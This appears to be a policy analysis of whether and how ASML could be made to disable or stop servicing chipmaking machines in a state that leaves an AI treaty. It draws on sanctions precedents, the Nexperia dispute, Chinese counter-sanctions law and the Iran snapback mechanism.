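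The ruling agreed with official European policy. In August the European Community had protested to Washington that the rules violated the principles of territory and nationality, which *EC Comments* (2023) calls the two generally accepted bases of jurisdiction.

*Taking Peacetime Trade Sanctions to the Limit* (Perlow, 1983) describes how the French government, without waiting for a court, requisitioned the services of Dresser France, an American-owned company, to make it deliver compressors for the pipeline. French police supervised the loading on 26 August. That afternoon, the US Commerce Department revoked the company's export licences and barred it from all dealings in American exports. The commerce secretary estimated that such orders would cost Dresser France and three other European companies between $75 million and $600 million each in lost sales over three years, and American companies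 about $600 million.

Reagan soon limited the penalties to oil and gas equipment, partly because the broader version might have ruined John Brown, a British company, and embarrassed Margaret Thatcher. He lifted the sanctions on 13 November, less than two months after the Dutch court's Sensor ruling on geophones, and announced an agreement with the Europeans on trade and credit. Three hours later, the French foreign ministry said France was not a party to the agreement. The quarrel between the allies probably did far more to end the embargo than the Dutch ruling did.

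### What has changed in the law

A Dutch court would now approach Sensor's defence differently, because the EU's Rome I regulation has since 2009 set the rules for bans that come from outside the law governing a contract. The court may always apply overriding Dutch rules. It may also give effect to those of the country where the work takes place, if they make the work illegal. For a machine in Shanghai that country is China, so an American ban would not qualify. But the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that judges can still take other foreign bans into account as facts, so ASML could argue that American penalties would make performance practically impossible.

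In 2020, a Rotterdam court rejected a Dutch company's argument that American sanctions excused it from a contract. The company, Pipe Survey, had agreed to inspect pipelines in Iran for an Iranian company, PGP. The United States then restored its sanctions, which forbade anyone to send Iran goods with more than 10 percent American content. Pipe Survey stopped work and pleaded force majeure. According to Taylor Wessing's *Flowchart niet-nakoming overeenkomsten* (2020), the court accepted that the company would very probably have lost its ability to work in the United States. It ruled against Pipe Survey because the company had not shown a real risk to its survival or any other consequence it could not overcome.

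ASML would have a better case than Pipe Survey because it cannot build its machines without American components. If Washington threatened to cut off those components, ASML could plausibly argue that its survival was at risk. The threat of a fine would be a much weaker excuse, so a harsher American threat would give ASML a stronger defence against its customer.

The EU could weaken that defence by adding the American law to its Blocking Statute. Tehran Bureau's *Dutch court finds “force majeure” argument inadmissible* claims that the Rotterdam court relied on this statute, though Taylor Wessing's account does not mention it.

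These risks matter mainly when the United States acts without the Netherlands. If Dutch or EU law itself prohibited the servicing, ASML could tell a Dutch judge that the work was illegal, and a customer could hardly get an order like the one CEP won. The Sensor ruling would therefore be of little use to a withdrawing state facing a united coalition.

### Microsoft's two disputes in 2025

Microsoft is a useful comparison because it can cut customers off remotely and has done so at least once over sanctions. Nayara Energy, which is about 49 percent owned by Russia's Rosneft, runs a large oil refinery in the Indian state of Gujarat. The EU imposed sanctions on Nayara on 18 July 2025. Four days later the company lost access to its Microsoft email, the Teams messaging service and some of its own data. There is no public record of European officials ordering Microsoft to cut Nayara off. Microsoft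 is American but runs much of its international business from Ireland, and it apparently decided that the EU's restrictions applied.

Nayara sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court, arguing that it had paid for its licences in full and that neither Indian nor American law required the suspension. Microsoft restored the services by 30 July, before the court had ruled, and the case ended. Microsoft said publicly only that it was in talks with the EU about continuing service. Perhaps European officials reassured Microsoft, or perhaps its lawyers expected to lose in a country where it has a large business. Nayara had meanwhile moved its email to an Indian provider, Rediff.

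The other dispute concerns the International Criminal Court in The Hague. In February 2025 President Trump authorized sanctions on people involved in the court's investigations of Americans and Israelis, and his administration applied them to the prosecutor, Karim Khan. The sanctions barred Americans from providing him with services. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had switched to Proton, a Swiss provider.

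Microsoft replied that it had never ceased or suspended its services to the court. It acknowledged being in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official's "disconnection", but would not say who had disconnected him. Both accounts could be roughly true if the court's own staff disconnected him under pressure from Microsoft. The sanctions named only him and did not require Microsoft to cut off the court.

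Microsoft's customers were alarmed. Handelsblatt reported in October 2025 that the court had decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package. Microsoft had already tried to calm European governments in April 2025 by promising to contest in court any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. It also promised to write this commitment into its contracts with them.

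Nayara's experience is encouraging for a chipmaker in a withdrawing state, because it suggests that suing immediately in a local court may work against a vendor that wants to keep doing business in the country. A reversible lock would make such a suit more attractive, because a judge could order ASML to lift it and fine the company daily until it did. However, Microsoft was risking its position in a growing market over one refinery. ASML might be acting against a whole country's chip industry with its own government's support, and might already have accepted the loss of its business there.

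### What ASML could lose in China

ASML's sales in 2025 were €32.7 billion. Press reports put China's share at either 29 or 33 percent, probably because they count different sales. China accounted for 33 percent of machine sales, the only sales that ASML's quarterly results break down by region. The 29 percent figure appears to come from the annual report, which breaks down all sales by region, including servicing and upgrades. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) applies the 33 percent to total sales, which would overstate ASML's Chinese revenue by more than €1 billion.

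The two percentages also give a rough estimate of revenue from servicing in China. Machine sales were about €24.5 billion in 2025, so China's 33 percent was about €8.1 billion. China's 29 percent of total sales was about €9.5 billion. The difference of €1.4 billion would be servicing and upgrades. Rounding alone could change that figure by €300 million either way, but it fits the $1 billion to $1.5 billion that IO+ describes as the usual estimate of the service revenue at stake.

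ASML expected China's share of its sales to fall to about 20 percent in 2026, and it reported 19 percent for the first nine months. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, warned that a full ban on servicing could cut revenue by 14 to 15 percent and operating income by 16 to 17 percent. Servicing in China brings in about 4 percent of revenue, so he must have included lost machine sales. That is reasonable, since few chipmakers would spend tens of millions of euros on a machine that its maker might not be allowed to repair. If China accounts for a fifth of ASML's sales, Dassen's estimate means losing nearly three-quarters of its sales there.

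IO+ counts more than 300 ASML machines in China, but that figure probably covers only the more advanced DUV models, because ASML has sold older ones there for decades. Chinese chipmakers spent more than $13 billion on DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026. The memory makers CXMT and YMTC have reportedly stockpiled enough of them for three years of expansion. IO+ expects the share of working chips at Chinese factories to start falling within 12 to 18 months if ASML stops maintaining the machines.

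The loss could also be permanent. During the Kennedy administration, the US government got West German companies to cancel contracts to supply the Soviet Union with wide steel pipe. Perlow cites George Ball, then a US under secretary of state, who recalled that the Soviet ambassador later thanked him for it. The cancellation had forced the Soviet Union to build its own pipe mills.

### Refusing service and damaging property

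A customer whose vendor stopped servicing its machines would have a fairly ordinary claim for breach of contract. Industrial contracts usually cap damages and exclude lost production, and they often excuse a party that has to obey export controls. ASML's contracts with Chinese chipmakers are not public, so it is unclear which law governs them, whether disputes go to arbitration, or whether an American ban would excuse ASML.

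The Dutch government has not said whether a service ban would expose ASML to such claims. Trade minister Sjoerdsma left the question open in May in a parliamentary exchange with Hoogeveen (Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma, 2026, *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen*). On 21 May, two other MPs, Bühler and Lohman, asked how real the risk of such claims was for ASML and its Dutch suppliers, in a question published by the Tweede Kamer. In his reply of 15 June, Sjoerdsma (2026) mostly referred them back to the May answer, so a company deciding whether to cut off a customer still lacks a firm answer from its own government.

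Remote disablement would expose ASML to much more serious claims than refusing repairs, which at most breaks a promise. A vendor that sends a command to stop a working machine interferes with the customer's property, so the customer could sue in tort, the law of wrongs that don't depend on a contract. Courts might also refuse to enforce caps on damages. Dutch courts are reluctant to let a company limit its liability for harm it caused on purpose, and China's civil code voids contract terms that excuse deliberate damage to the other side's property.

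A vendor that disables a customer's product on its own authority can end up in court. In 1990 Logisticon, an American software supplier, used a telephone connection to disable the warehouse software of the cosmetics company Revlon, which had withheld payment because it was unhappy with the product. Revlon couldn't ship from two distribution centres for about three days. It sued, and the companies settled. Logisticon could at least cite an unpaid bill, whereas ASML's customer would probably have paid for everything.

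Disabling a machine could also be a crime. A 2013 EU directive requires every member state to punish people who intentionally and "without right" seriously hinder an information system. A valid order from the Dutch government would presumably supply that right in the Netherlands, but an order from Washington might not. China's criminal code also punishes people who stop a computer system from working, with more than five years in prison in the worst cases.

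Chinese courts have considered remote locks on machines. Zoomlion could track and lock concrete pump trucks that customers were buying in instalments. A court in Changsha convicted a man who had disabled this system for buyers, and in 2018 the Supreme People's Court published the decision as guidance for other judges. The conviction suggests that Chinese courts can tolerate a vendor's lock if the buyer agreed to it. But the court also treated a machine's remote monitoring system as a computer system under the criminal code, which would help a prosecutor charge ASML's engineers for disabling tools.

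| What the vendor does | Likely claims | Best defence |
|---|---|---|
| Stops servicing | Breach of contract | Servicing has become illegal, or force majeure |
| Withholds a periodic authorization | Breach of contract, and tort if the vendor hid the feature | The customer accepted the condition when it bought the machine |
| Locks the machine reversibly | Breach of contract, tort and computer sabotage | A government order, or the customer's consent in the contract |
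| Damages the machine | The same, plus the cost of repairing or replacing it | A government order |

Letting an authorization lapse is legally safer for the vendor than sending a shutdown command, provided the contract says the machine needs a valid authorization to run. The vendor could then argue that it sold the machine on those terms and merely declined to renew. A hidden requirement would be much harder to defend, and a judge might see it as sabotage prepared in advance.

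### Chinese law against foreign sanctions

A vendor that cuts off a customer on a government's orders can use those orders as a defence only in countries whose courts accept them. China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 forbids anyone to carry out or help carry out foreign measures that discriminate against Chinese people and companies, and it lets the victims sue for damages in Chinese courts. If ASML argued in its defence that it had obeyed an American or Dutch order, it would be admitting to what the law forbids.

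China added to these risks in 2026 with new decrees. According to IO+, they allow Beijing to severely punish a foreign company that breaches a contract to comply with another country's sanctions. Sjoerdsma told MPs that one decree lets China take countermeasures that may apply outside China. China also announced a list of foreign organizations and people that help enforce other countries' extraterritorial laws. Sjoerdsma would not speculate about what a listing would mean for Dutch companies.

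ASML might argue that a treaty penalty is not discriminatory, especially if China had signed the treaty and accepted the penalty. A Chinese court would be unlikely to agree after Beijing had repudiated the treaty. A judgment against ASML would matter most for what the company still had in China, such as subsidiaries, stocks of parts, unpaid invoices and employees. A Dutch court would probably refuse to enforce the judgment if Dutch law had required the shutdown, but courts in other countries might enforce it.

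Employees are the hardest for a vendor to protect. China can stop people from leaving the country over a legal dispute, and it could prosecute local staff who knew nothing about the command to disable the machines. ASML would want its foreign staff out first, but China would notice a sudden departure and could disconnect the machines before the command arrived. Many of ASML's engineers in China are Chinese citizens who have no other country to go home to. A responsible executive might refuse to send the command because of the risk to employees, even if every financial loss were covered.

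Neither Taiwan nor South Korea has a comparable law against obeying foreign sanctions, but ordinary contract and property claims could still be enormous because their factories make so many of the world's advanced chips. ASML also depends on TSMC, Samsung and SK hynix for most of its future EUV sales, so it might hesitate longer to disable a Korean factory than a Chinese one, whatever the law allowed.

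### What would make a vendor comply

ASML's executives would first want a written order under a statute that clearly covers shutdowns. Such an order would make disablement a legal duty, which is easier to explain to a judge and shareholders than a choice. It should also protect the company from claims. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act already bars American courts from holding people liable for following its instructions in good faith. Because that protection applies in American courts, it would help Cymer in California more than ASML in Veldhoven.

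The EU's sanctions on Russia are a better model for ASML. They forbid anyone in the EU to satisfy claims from listed Russian parties over contracts that the sanctions disrupted. Since 2024 they have also let European companies sue in European courts to recover losses from lawsuits that certain Russian claimants brought elsewhere. A treaty could require all its members to adopt similar rules, so that a withdrawing state's chipmaker could not win a judgment in Beijing and then collect on it in Tokyo or California.

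An indemnity is a promise to cover someone's losses, and Dassen's estimate gives a rough idea of how large one for ASML would be. Applied to the company's 2025 results, the estimate comes to about €4.7 billion a year in lost revenue and a little under €2 billion in lost operating income. The treaty's members could easily afford to cover the lost operating income, which is the figure that matters to shareholders. Property claims could cost much more if the command ruined the machines, since Chinese chipmakers spent over $13 billion on them in little more than two years. That risk is another reason to prefer a reversible lock.

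Governments have paid for decisions like this before. After Russia annexed Crimea, France refused to deliver two Mistral warships to Russia, and in 2015 it repaid about €950 million. But France was returning money for ships it had kept. Compensating ASML for years of lost business would be harder, because ASML and the treasuries would probably disagree over how many machines China would otherwise have bought.

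Waiting until a crisis to negotiate an indemnity would weaken the threat, because the withdrawing state could expect the vendor to stall until someone agreed to pay. If the members publicly committed to covering ASML's losses when the agreement began, the withdrawing state would have less reason to count on the company's reluctance. The guarantee should also cover Nikon, Canon and the main suppliers of parts.

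The customer's consent would help the vendor even more than money. A sales contract could state that the vendor may lock the machine if the customer's government gives notice of withdrawal, and that the customer waives any claim. Governments can require such clauses. Since March 2024, the EU has required exporters of certain sensitive goods to prohibit re-export to Russia in their contracts. ASML could insist on a shutdown clause when it sells new machines and when it renews service contracts for old ones. A chipmaker that refused could lose ASML's support.

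A Chinese court might still hold the clause void as contrary to public policy, but it would make ASML's position much stronger everywhere else, and the customer would know what to expect. The clause would also have to limit ASML's discretion, because few chipmakers would sign a contract that let ASML, or a government pressuring it, decide alone that a withdrawal had occurred.

### How other customers might react

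ASML's customers can now only suspect that it could shut down their machines. If it did this to one customer, the others would have to plan for it. Microsoft's experience suggests that customers would first demand guarantees, and only the most exposed would leave. The International Criminal Court could replace its office software within months or years, but a chipmaker that needs EUV machines has no other supplier. Buyers of DUV machines could order from Nikon, unless Japan had joined the shutdown.

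Other customers' reaction would also depend on how the shutdown came about. If a treaty had set out the conditions in advance and the target had clearly met them, a chipmaker in a country that intended to stay in the treaty could regard its own risk as small. A shutdown ordered by telephone from Washington would frighten all of ASML's customers, including TSMC and Samsung. Their governments might then pay to develop a rival to ASML, though that could take a decade or more.

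In practice, customers would most likely demand machines that keep running without a connection to ASML, and the right to inspect or delay its software updates. Chipmakers could justify both demands as protection against hackers. If ASML agreed, the next shutdown would be much harder to carry out, so the treaty would have to forbid such concessions or at least make vendors report them.

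## The Dutch order against Nexperia and China's response

An AI agreement's members could compensate ASML for lawsuits and lost sales after a shutdown, but they would still face retaliation from the withdrawing state. In 2025, a Dutch minister used a 1952 emergency law to issue an order against Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen. Four days later, China retaliated by restricting exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites. Carmakers ran short of chips, and the minister suspended the order after 50 days.

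### September to November 2025

Nexperia makes simple, cheap chips for cars and consumer electronics. Its factories in Germany and Britain produce most of its silicon wafers. Its plants in China, Malaysia and the Philippines cut the wafers into chips, then package and test them, so neither half of the company can supply customers without the other. Wingtech, a Chinese electronics company, bought a majority stake in 2019.

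In *Brief van de minister van Economische Zaken*, economy minister Vincent Karremans (2025) gave parliament a timeline of the dispute. On 18 September his ministry received reports that Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was moving money, technology and intellectual property to a foreign company he controlled. There were also advanced plans to close or shrink the European sites once enough had been moved.

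Zhang's lawyer later explained part of this differently, saying that Nexperia had explored selling its European factories to reduce the risk of an American blacklisting, according to IO+'s *Dutch court orders investigation over Nexperia's conduct* (2026). Nexperia did face that risk, because Wingtech was on the US Entity List and, on 29 September, the Affiliates Rule extended the list's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms. American officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would almost certainly need a new chief executive to get an exemption.

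Karremans decided in principle to intervene on 25 September and issued the order on 30 September. The order barred Nexperia from changing its assets, intellectual property, business activities or personnel for one year, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). The minister could block or reverse company decisions that might harm European supply, but regular production could continue, according to the Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025).

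On 1 October several Nexperia directors took their own complaint to the Enterprise Chamber, the division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that hears disputes over how companies are run. The chamber suspended Zhang within a day. After a hearing it also appointed an outside director with a decisive vote and put all but one of the company's shares under an administrator. The government stresses that the court acted independently, although the State had joined the case and supported the directors.

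China announced on 4 October that Nexperia's Chinese sites would need licences to deliver to customers. Long and uncertain licensing procedures then caused shortages. Honda had to stop making some cars, and Mercedes-Benz was among the carmakers looking for alternatives, according to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*. In November Honda put the cost of the chip shortage at about 150 billion yen (roughly $1 billion).

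Presidents Trump and Xi met on 30 October, and two days later the White House disclosed in a fact sheet that they had discussed restoring Nexperia's deliveries. Dutch officials went to Beijing on 18 November, and Karremans suspended his order the next day.

| Interval | Days |
|---|---|
| First reports about Zhang to the Dutch order | 12 |
| Dutch order to China's export restriction | 4 |
| Export restriction to the White House fact sheet | 28 |
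| Fact sheet to suspension of the order | 18 |

China's restriction was in force for 46 days before the Dutch suspended the order. China reacted this strongly even though the order stopped no machines. Karremans wrote in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de minister van Economische Zaken* (2025) that he had designed it so that production and exports could, and even had to, continue everywhere. A lithography shutdown would deliberately stop production, so the members of an agreement should expect a faster and harsher response.

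### Nexperia a year later

The dispute continued after the suspension. Nexperia's headquarters and its Chinese unit stopped cooperating in late 2025. The Chinese unit complained that headquarters had interrupted its wafer shipments, and headquarters replied that the unit was ignoring instructions. In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered a formal investigation and left its October measures in place.

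Wingtech and Nexperia have since sued each other. In May Wingtech asked a court in Dongguan, where Nexperia has its main Chinese plant, for 8 billion yuan (more than $1 billion) in damages. It claims that Nexperia and others unlawfully helped enforce "discriminatory restrictive measures", according to China Daily's *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia* (2026). The court froze about 2.14 billion yuan of assets in August. In Amsterdam, Nexperia is suing Wingtech, Zhang and two Chinese Nexperia companies for $2 billion. Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026) reports that Nexperia accuses them of building a separate supply chain in China that now competes with it, and that Wingtech rejects the allegations.

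On 11 November 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw two of its claims in China within seven days. Wingtech had demanded an end to the Dutch investigation in one claim and, in the other, all of Nexperia's shares free of charge if the investigation continued. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that violating the ruling carries fines of up to €300 million. Wingtech plans to appeal and says the ruling has no legal effect in China.

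The court-appointed officials say Wingtech now controls Nexperia's Chinese subsidiaries. Nexperia is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines, and the officials are looking for investors. Wingtech says the officials proposed that it keep the Chinese subsidiaries and accept a minority stake in the rest of Nexperia. The officials deny that they are currently trying to divide the company.

Wingtech's revenue fell 93 percent in the first nine months of 2026, and it lost 623 million yuan after making a profit of 1.5 billion yuan a year earlier, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). Much of the fall in revenue presumably came from removing Nexperia's sales from Wingtech's accounts, so the damage to the underlying business was probably smaller than the 93 percent drop suggests.

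In practice, each side has kept control of the factories on its own territory. This is a discouraging precedent for controlling lithography tools from abroad, because the tools would be on the withdrawing state's territory. Nexperia's headquarters lost control of its Chinese plants even though it legally owned them. ASML would be in a weaker position, because it doesn't own the machines it would have to stop.

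### What the Goods Availability Act allows

The law that Karremans used, the Wet beschikbaarheid goederen, had never been invoked before. Its original text, Staatsblad's *Wet van 10 Juli 1952* (1952), lets any minister give an order, provided the economy minister agrees. The order can go to anyone who owns, possesses, uses or otherwise holds a good, and goods include intangible property. A minister can:

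- forbid changes to a good, its condition, its location or how the holder uses it
- require specified changes of the same kinds
- forbid the holder to consume or process it
- require the holder to maintain it

An individual order takes effect when the government delivers it. It needs no vote in parliament, court approval or declared state of emergency, although the company can challenge it in court afterwards. Under the 1952 text, anyone who deliberately disobeys can go to prison for up to two years. The minister can also have the ordered work done at the offender's expense, and the offender's staff must help.

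The law originally concerned war, the danger of war and related circumstances, but its current wording covers keeping goods available "in preparation for emergencies". In the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Verouden, Kouwenhoven en Saris* (2025), Karremans told MPs that a serious threat to Dutch economic security can count as an emergency, and that the emergency only has to be conceivable.

### Whether a minister could use it on ASML

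An attempt to build forbidden AI would easily meet that standard, and parts of the law seem well suited to ordering a shutdown. Disabling a tool changes its condition, the definition of goods probably covers software, and the law expressly allows the place of compliance to be outside the kingdom.

The law's purpose is the main obstacle to using it to order a shutdown. A minister may give an order only to keep goods available, and disabling a machine makes both the machine and the chips it would have produced unavailable. A government lawyer could argue that the shutdown protects the supply of something else, but a judge would probably find that argument strained.

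A similar order to ASML may also fail to reach the tools it has sold, because its customers own and hold them. Karremans told MPs in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Oualhadj (D66) aan de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025) that his order could protect assets outside the EU because Nexperia's head office controlled its foreign subsidiaries, though he said the management's cooperation was very important. TSMC and SMIC are not subsidiaries of ASML. A minister could try to order changes to software that ASML still owns, or to ASML's servers, but nobody has tested whether that would be a lawful way to stop a customer's machine.

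The law is better suited to withdrawing service. A minister could forbid ASML to move spare parts out of the Netherlands, on the grounds that European factories might run short. The minister could perhaps also stop ASML from issuing periodic authorizations, if its tools needed them, but would again have to connect the order to the availability of goods.

Dutch law already requires the State to compensate holders who suffer damage because of an order, which is part of the indemnity ASML would want. The customer might also claim compensation.

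Other Dutch emergency laws look no more promising. Many of their powers take effect only when the government activates them by royal decree on the prime minister's proposal. This procedure was added to the law on state secrets, for example (Staatsblad, 1996). The *Wet van 24 juni 1939* (1939) concerns the distribution of scarce goods in war or other emergencies, which has little to do with disabling machines abroad.

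The Sanctions Act of 1977 may be a better basis, though it isn't an emergency law. It lets the government make binding rules to carry out international agreements on peace and security. If an AI treaty required a shutdown, ministers could try to make a rule requiring ASML to carry it out. But sanctions normally forbid actions, so an order to disable someone's equipment would be unusual. It would be safer for parliament to pass a specific law when it approved the treaty.

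### How much notice allies received

The Dutch government did not tell its allies about the order in advance. It told Britain and Germany on 30 September, the day it issued the order, because Nexperia had factories there and Karremans wanted help supervising them. It told the United States almost immediately because of the Affiliates Rule, and China because of a "no surprises" policy. The European Commission learned soon afterwards, but Karremans gave MPs no exact date.

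Before issuing the order, Karremans contacted the prime minister, the deputy prime ministers and the ministers for foreign affairs, defence and foreign trade. He told MPs that he kept the group small because a leak could have caused the harm he was trying to prevent. The public and parliament learned of the order on 12 October, after Wingtech disclosed it.

The secrecy was imperfect even before that. On 1 October the Staatscourant, the government gazette, published the *Aanwijzingsbesluit toezichthoudende ambtenaren Wet beschikbaarheid goederen* (2025), which named the officials who would supervise compliance with a law that no one had ever used. The decision didn't mention Nexperia, but a state expecting a shutdown would have people reading the gazette who could have noticed it.

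A shutdown would need at least as much secrecy as the Nexperia order, since the owner could disconnect the tools after a leak. But allies who learn about it on the day it happens have no chance to prepare for retaliation. The Nexperia order was a Dutch decision, yet it led to stoppages at a Japanese carmaker. Karremans says European partners repeatedly expressed support despite their concern about shortages. They might be less forgiving after a much larger disruption. If the Dutch and their allies agreed on the conditions for a shutdown years earlier, the Dutch could keep the exact time secret without the policy surprising their allies.

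### Did the Dutch give in?

Karremans appears to have yielded to China. He meant his order to last a year but suspended it after seven weeks, while companies were still short of chips. In his letter of 19 November, he wrote that a suspension would help the talks with China and that he trusted China to continue issuing export licences, which made it fairly clear that the suspension and the licences were connected. Less than a week earlier, he had told The Guardian "I would do it all again", as an MP from the Volt party pointed out in a Tweede Kamer debate in December.

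The minister had, however, already achieved most of what he wanted. The court had removed Zhang and taken away Wingtech's voting rights, and he saw no sign that Nexperia was still moving assets out of Europe. China had also begun to grant export licences before he suspended the order. He described China's measures as "a show of goodwill" in the Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025), but some news reports wrongly applied the phrase to his own decision. Nexperia still had to tell him about any transfer of production equipment or knowledge between its sites, and in December he said that the cabinet was keeping the order in reserve.

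I think the minister made a real concession under pressure when he suspended his order, but he gave up little. The court's measures had made most of the order redundant, and suspending it did not return control of Nexperia to Wingtech. China could press the minister to change his mind, but he had no power to lift the court's measures, which are still in force more than a year later.

After a lithography shutdown, the Dutch would have no such fallback. If ASML unlocked the machines, the factories would resume making forbidden chips and the coalition would have gained only a delay. If the dispute took as long as the Nexperia case, that delay would be about seven weeks plus the time needed to restart production. To gain more, the coalition would have to insist on lasting concessions before the machines were unlocked, such as readmitting inspectors and surrendering the chips already made.

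### What China could do after a shutdown

China's strongest economic weapon is probably rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets. China refines about nine-tenths of the world's supply. On 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them. By early June, carmakers in several countries had stopped some production.

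On 9 October, ten days after the United States introduced the Affiliates Rule, China announced that it would require licences for more rare earths and for some foreign-made products containing even tiny amounts of Chinese material. Officials would decide case by case on licences for use in advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. Three weeks later, Trump and Xi agreed on a truce under which China suspended the October rules for a year and the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule. China's licence requirements from April remained in force.

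The October dispute is more worrying for an AI agreement than the Nexperia dispute. The United States, which has far more economic power than the Netherlands, suspended a new export control within weeks of China announcing rare earth restrictions that had not fully taken effect. The truce also covered tariffs and other matters, so one can't attribute the suspension to rare earths alone. The truce is due to expire in January 2027, and China could quickly bring back the October rules because they are already written.

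These rules could hurt ASML directly, because its machines use rare-earth magnets to position wafers precisely. ASML could rely on its existing stocks for a while, but a long embargo would affect machines for every customer. China could also restrict gallium and germanium, as Toyota warned the Japanese government it might, and retaliate against ASML's staff and property in China.

China could also withhold simple chips again, though a broad shutdown of lithography tools might cause the same shortage even if China withheld nothing. Limiting the shutdown to immersion DUV machines, which aren't needed to make chips like Nexperia's, would spare much of that supply.

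Retaliation would hurt China as well. Nexperia's Chinese plant stopped receiving wafers from Europe, Wingtech lost most of its revenue, and every embargo encourages buyers to find other suppliers. A government that thought it was close to building superintelligence might accept those losses, or it might prefer to avoid a wider confrontation while it worked with the chips it had already made.

Taiwan or South Korea, which lack China's raw materials, could instead withhold advanced processors or memory chips, but the shutdown would already have stopped production of many of these chips.

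A reversible lock gives the target a reason to retaliate, because enough pressure might get the machines unlocked. The coalition could reduce that pressure by stockpiling magnets and simple chips before any member left. In the Nexperia case, carmakers were in trouble within a month. Stocks that lasted six months would give ministers much more time to hold out.

### The risk that China treats it as a cyberattack

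If ASML remotely shut down machines in Chinese factories, China could call it a cyberattack, as people would if hackers did it. International law would probably treat the shutdown as an act of the Dutch state if ASML acted on a Dutch order.

In 2019 the Dutch government told parliament that it could not rule out treating a cyber operation with very serious economic effects as a use of force, even if it caused no physical damage. China could apply that reasoning to a shutdown of its chip industry. A reversible lock that injures nobody would probably still fall short of an armed attack, the threshold for a state to use force in self-defense. But China's leaders would decide for themselves how to respond, perhaps with cyberattacks on ASML or on Dutch ports and power grids.

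If hundreds of machines stopped at once during a political crisis, officials in Beijing could also mistake the shutdown for the start of a wider attack on Chinese infrastructure. The coalition could reduce this risk by informing Beijing as soon as ASML sent the command, much as the Dutch informed China about the Nexperia order. The machines could finish the wafers they were working on and display the treaty provision that had triggered the lock.

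Letting a periodic authorization lapse would look less like an attack, because nobody would send anything into the factory. China could still call it sabotage if the customer had never agreed to the authorization requirement.

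## How a treaty body could trigger a shutdown

The Nexperia order was a Dutch decision, so China knew which government to press. Under an AI treaty, a body representing all the members could order a shutdown, and a Dutch minister could then claim to be carrying out an international obligation. But a body whose members have to agree can deadlock, especially if the withdrawing state or one of its allies has a veto. The diplomats who negotiated the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran solved the same problem with a procedure called snapback, which restores sanctions unless the UN Security Council votes to keep them lifted.

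### How snapback reversed the veto

In July 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The other participants were China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Six days later the Security Council endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231 and agreed to end its own sanctions once inspectors confirmed that Iran had taken the first steps. The inspectors confirmed this in January 2016.

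To bring the sanctions back in the usual way, the Council would have needed a new resolution, which Russia or China could have vetoed. Resolution 2231 turns the vote around. The full text is in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015), and the procedure has four steps:

1. A state participating in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance".
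2. If no member proposes a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted within 10 days, the Council's president has to propose one.
3. The Council votes on that resolution within 30 days of the notification.
4. Unless the Council adopts it, the old sanctions return at midnight after the thirtieth day.

A permanent member that wants the sanctions on Iran restored can veto the resolution that would keep them lifted. Sievers and Daws (2020), in *Action initiated by three European countries on Iran’s nuclear programme*, report that some Council diplomats called this "reversing the power of the veto". They also point out that the sanctions return if the resolution gets too few votes, so a state without a veto, such as Germany, could successfully trigger snapback.

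The notifying state doesn't have to prove its case to anyone. It can also stop the process by telling the Council within the 30 days that Iran has resolved the issue, which gives Iran a reason to make concessions before the period ends.

The resolution urges governments to prevent anyone in Iran from claiming compensation for contracts that the sanctions disrupted, and ASML would want similar protection. Under another provision, returning sanctions do not apply retroactively to existing contracts that were consistent with both the deal and the old sanctions. A treaty that copied this exemption carelessly would let a chipmaker secure service by signing a long contract just before its government announced its withdrawal.

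### The American attempt of 2020

President Trump took the United States out of the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018. In August 2020, after the UN Security Council refused to extend an expiring arms embargo on Iran, his administration tried to trigger the snapback of UN sanctions even though it had left the deal.

Sievers and Daws describe the dispute that had begun that January. John Bolton, Trump's former national security adviser, argued that the United States could still start the process. European governments disagreed because only a "participant State" may give notice and the United States had left. The American argument had some basis, since Resolution 2231 names the United States as a participant and has no clause removing a state that leaves.

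Secretary of State Mike Pompeo delivered the notification on 20 August. Thirteen of the other 14 Council members rejected it as invalid, and the Council's president said he could take no further action. Nobody put a resolution to a vote. Thirty days later the United States declared the sanctions restored, but almost every other government ignored the declaration. The Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

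The absence of a vote did not by itself bring the sanctions back, because snapback starts with a valid notification and each government decided for itself whether it had received one. In a similar dispute over lithography tools, the Dutch and Japanese governments' opinions would be decisive. An AI treaty should therefore specify exactly who can give notice, and whether a state keeps that right after it leaves or stops complying.

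### The restoration of 2025

France, Germany and the United Kingdom notified the Council on 28 August 2025. They had little time left, because the right to use snapback would expire with Resolution 2231 on 18 October. They had offered to postpone the deadline if Iran resumed negotiations, let inspectors back in and accounted for its enriched uranium.

On 19 September the resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received only four of the nine votes it needed. A week later the Council also rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the sanctions until 18 April 2026, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Security Council Resolution on Technical Extension of Resolution 2231* (2025). The sanctions returned on the night of 27 September. They require Iran to suspend uranium enrichment, and they bring back travel bans, asset freezes and an embargo on conventional arms, according to an editorial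 from the US government broadcaster VOA. The EU reinstated its own sanctions within two days.

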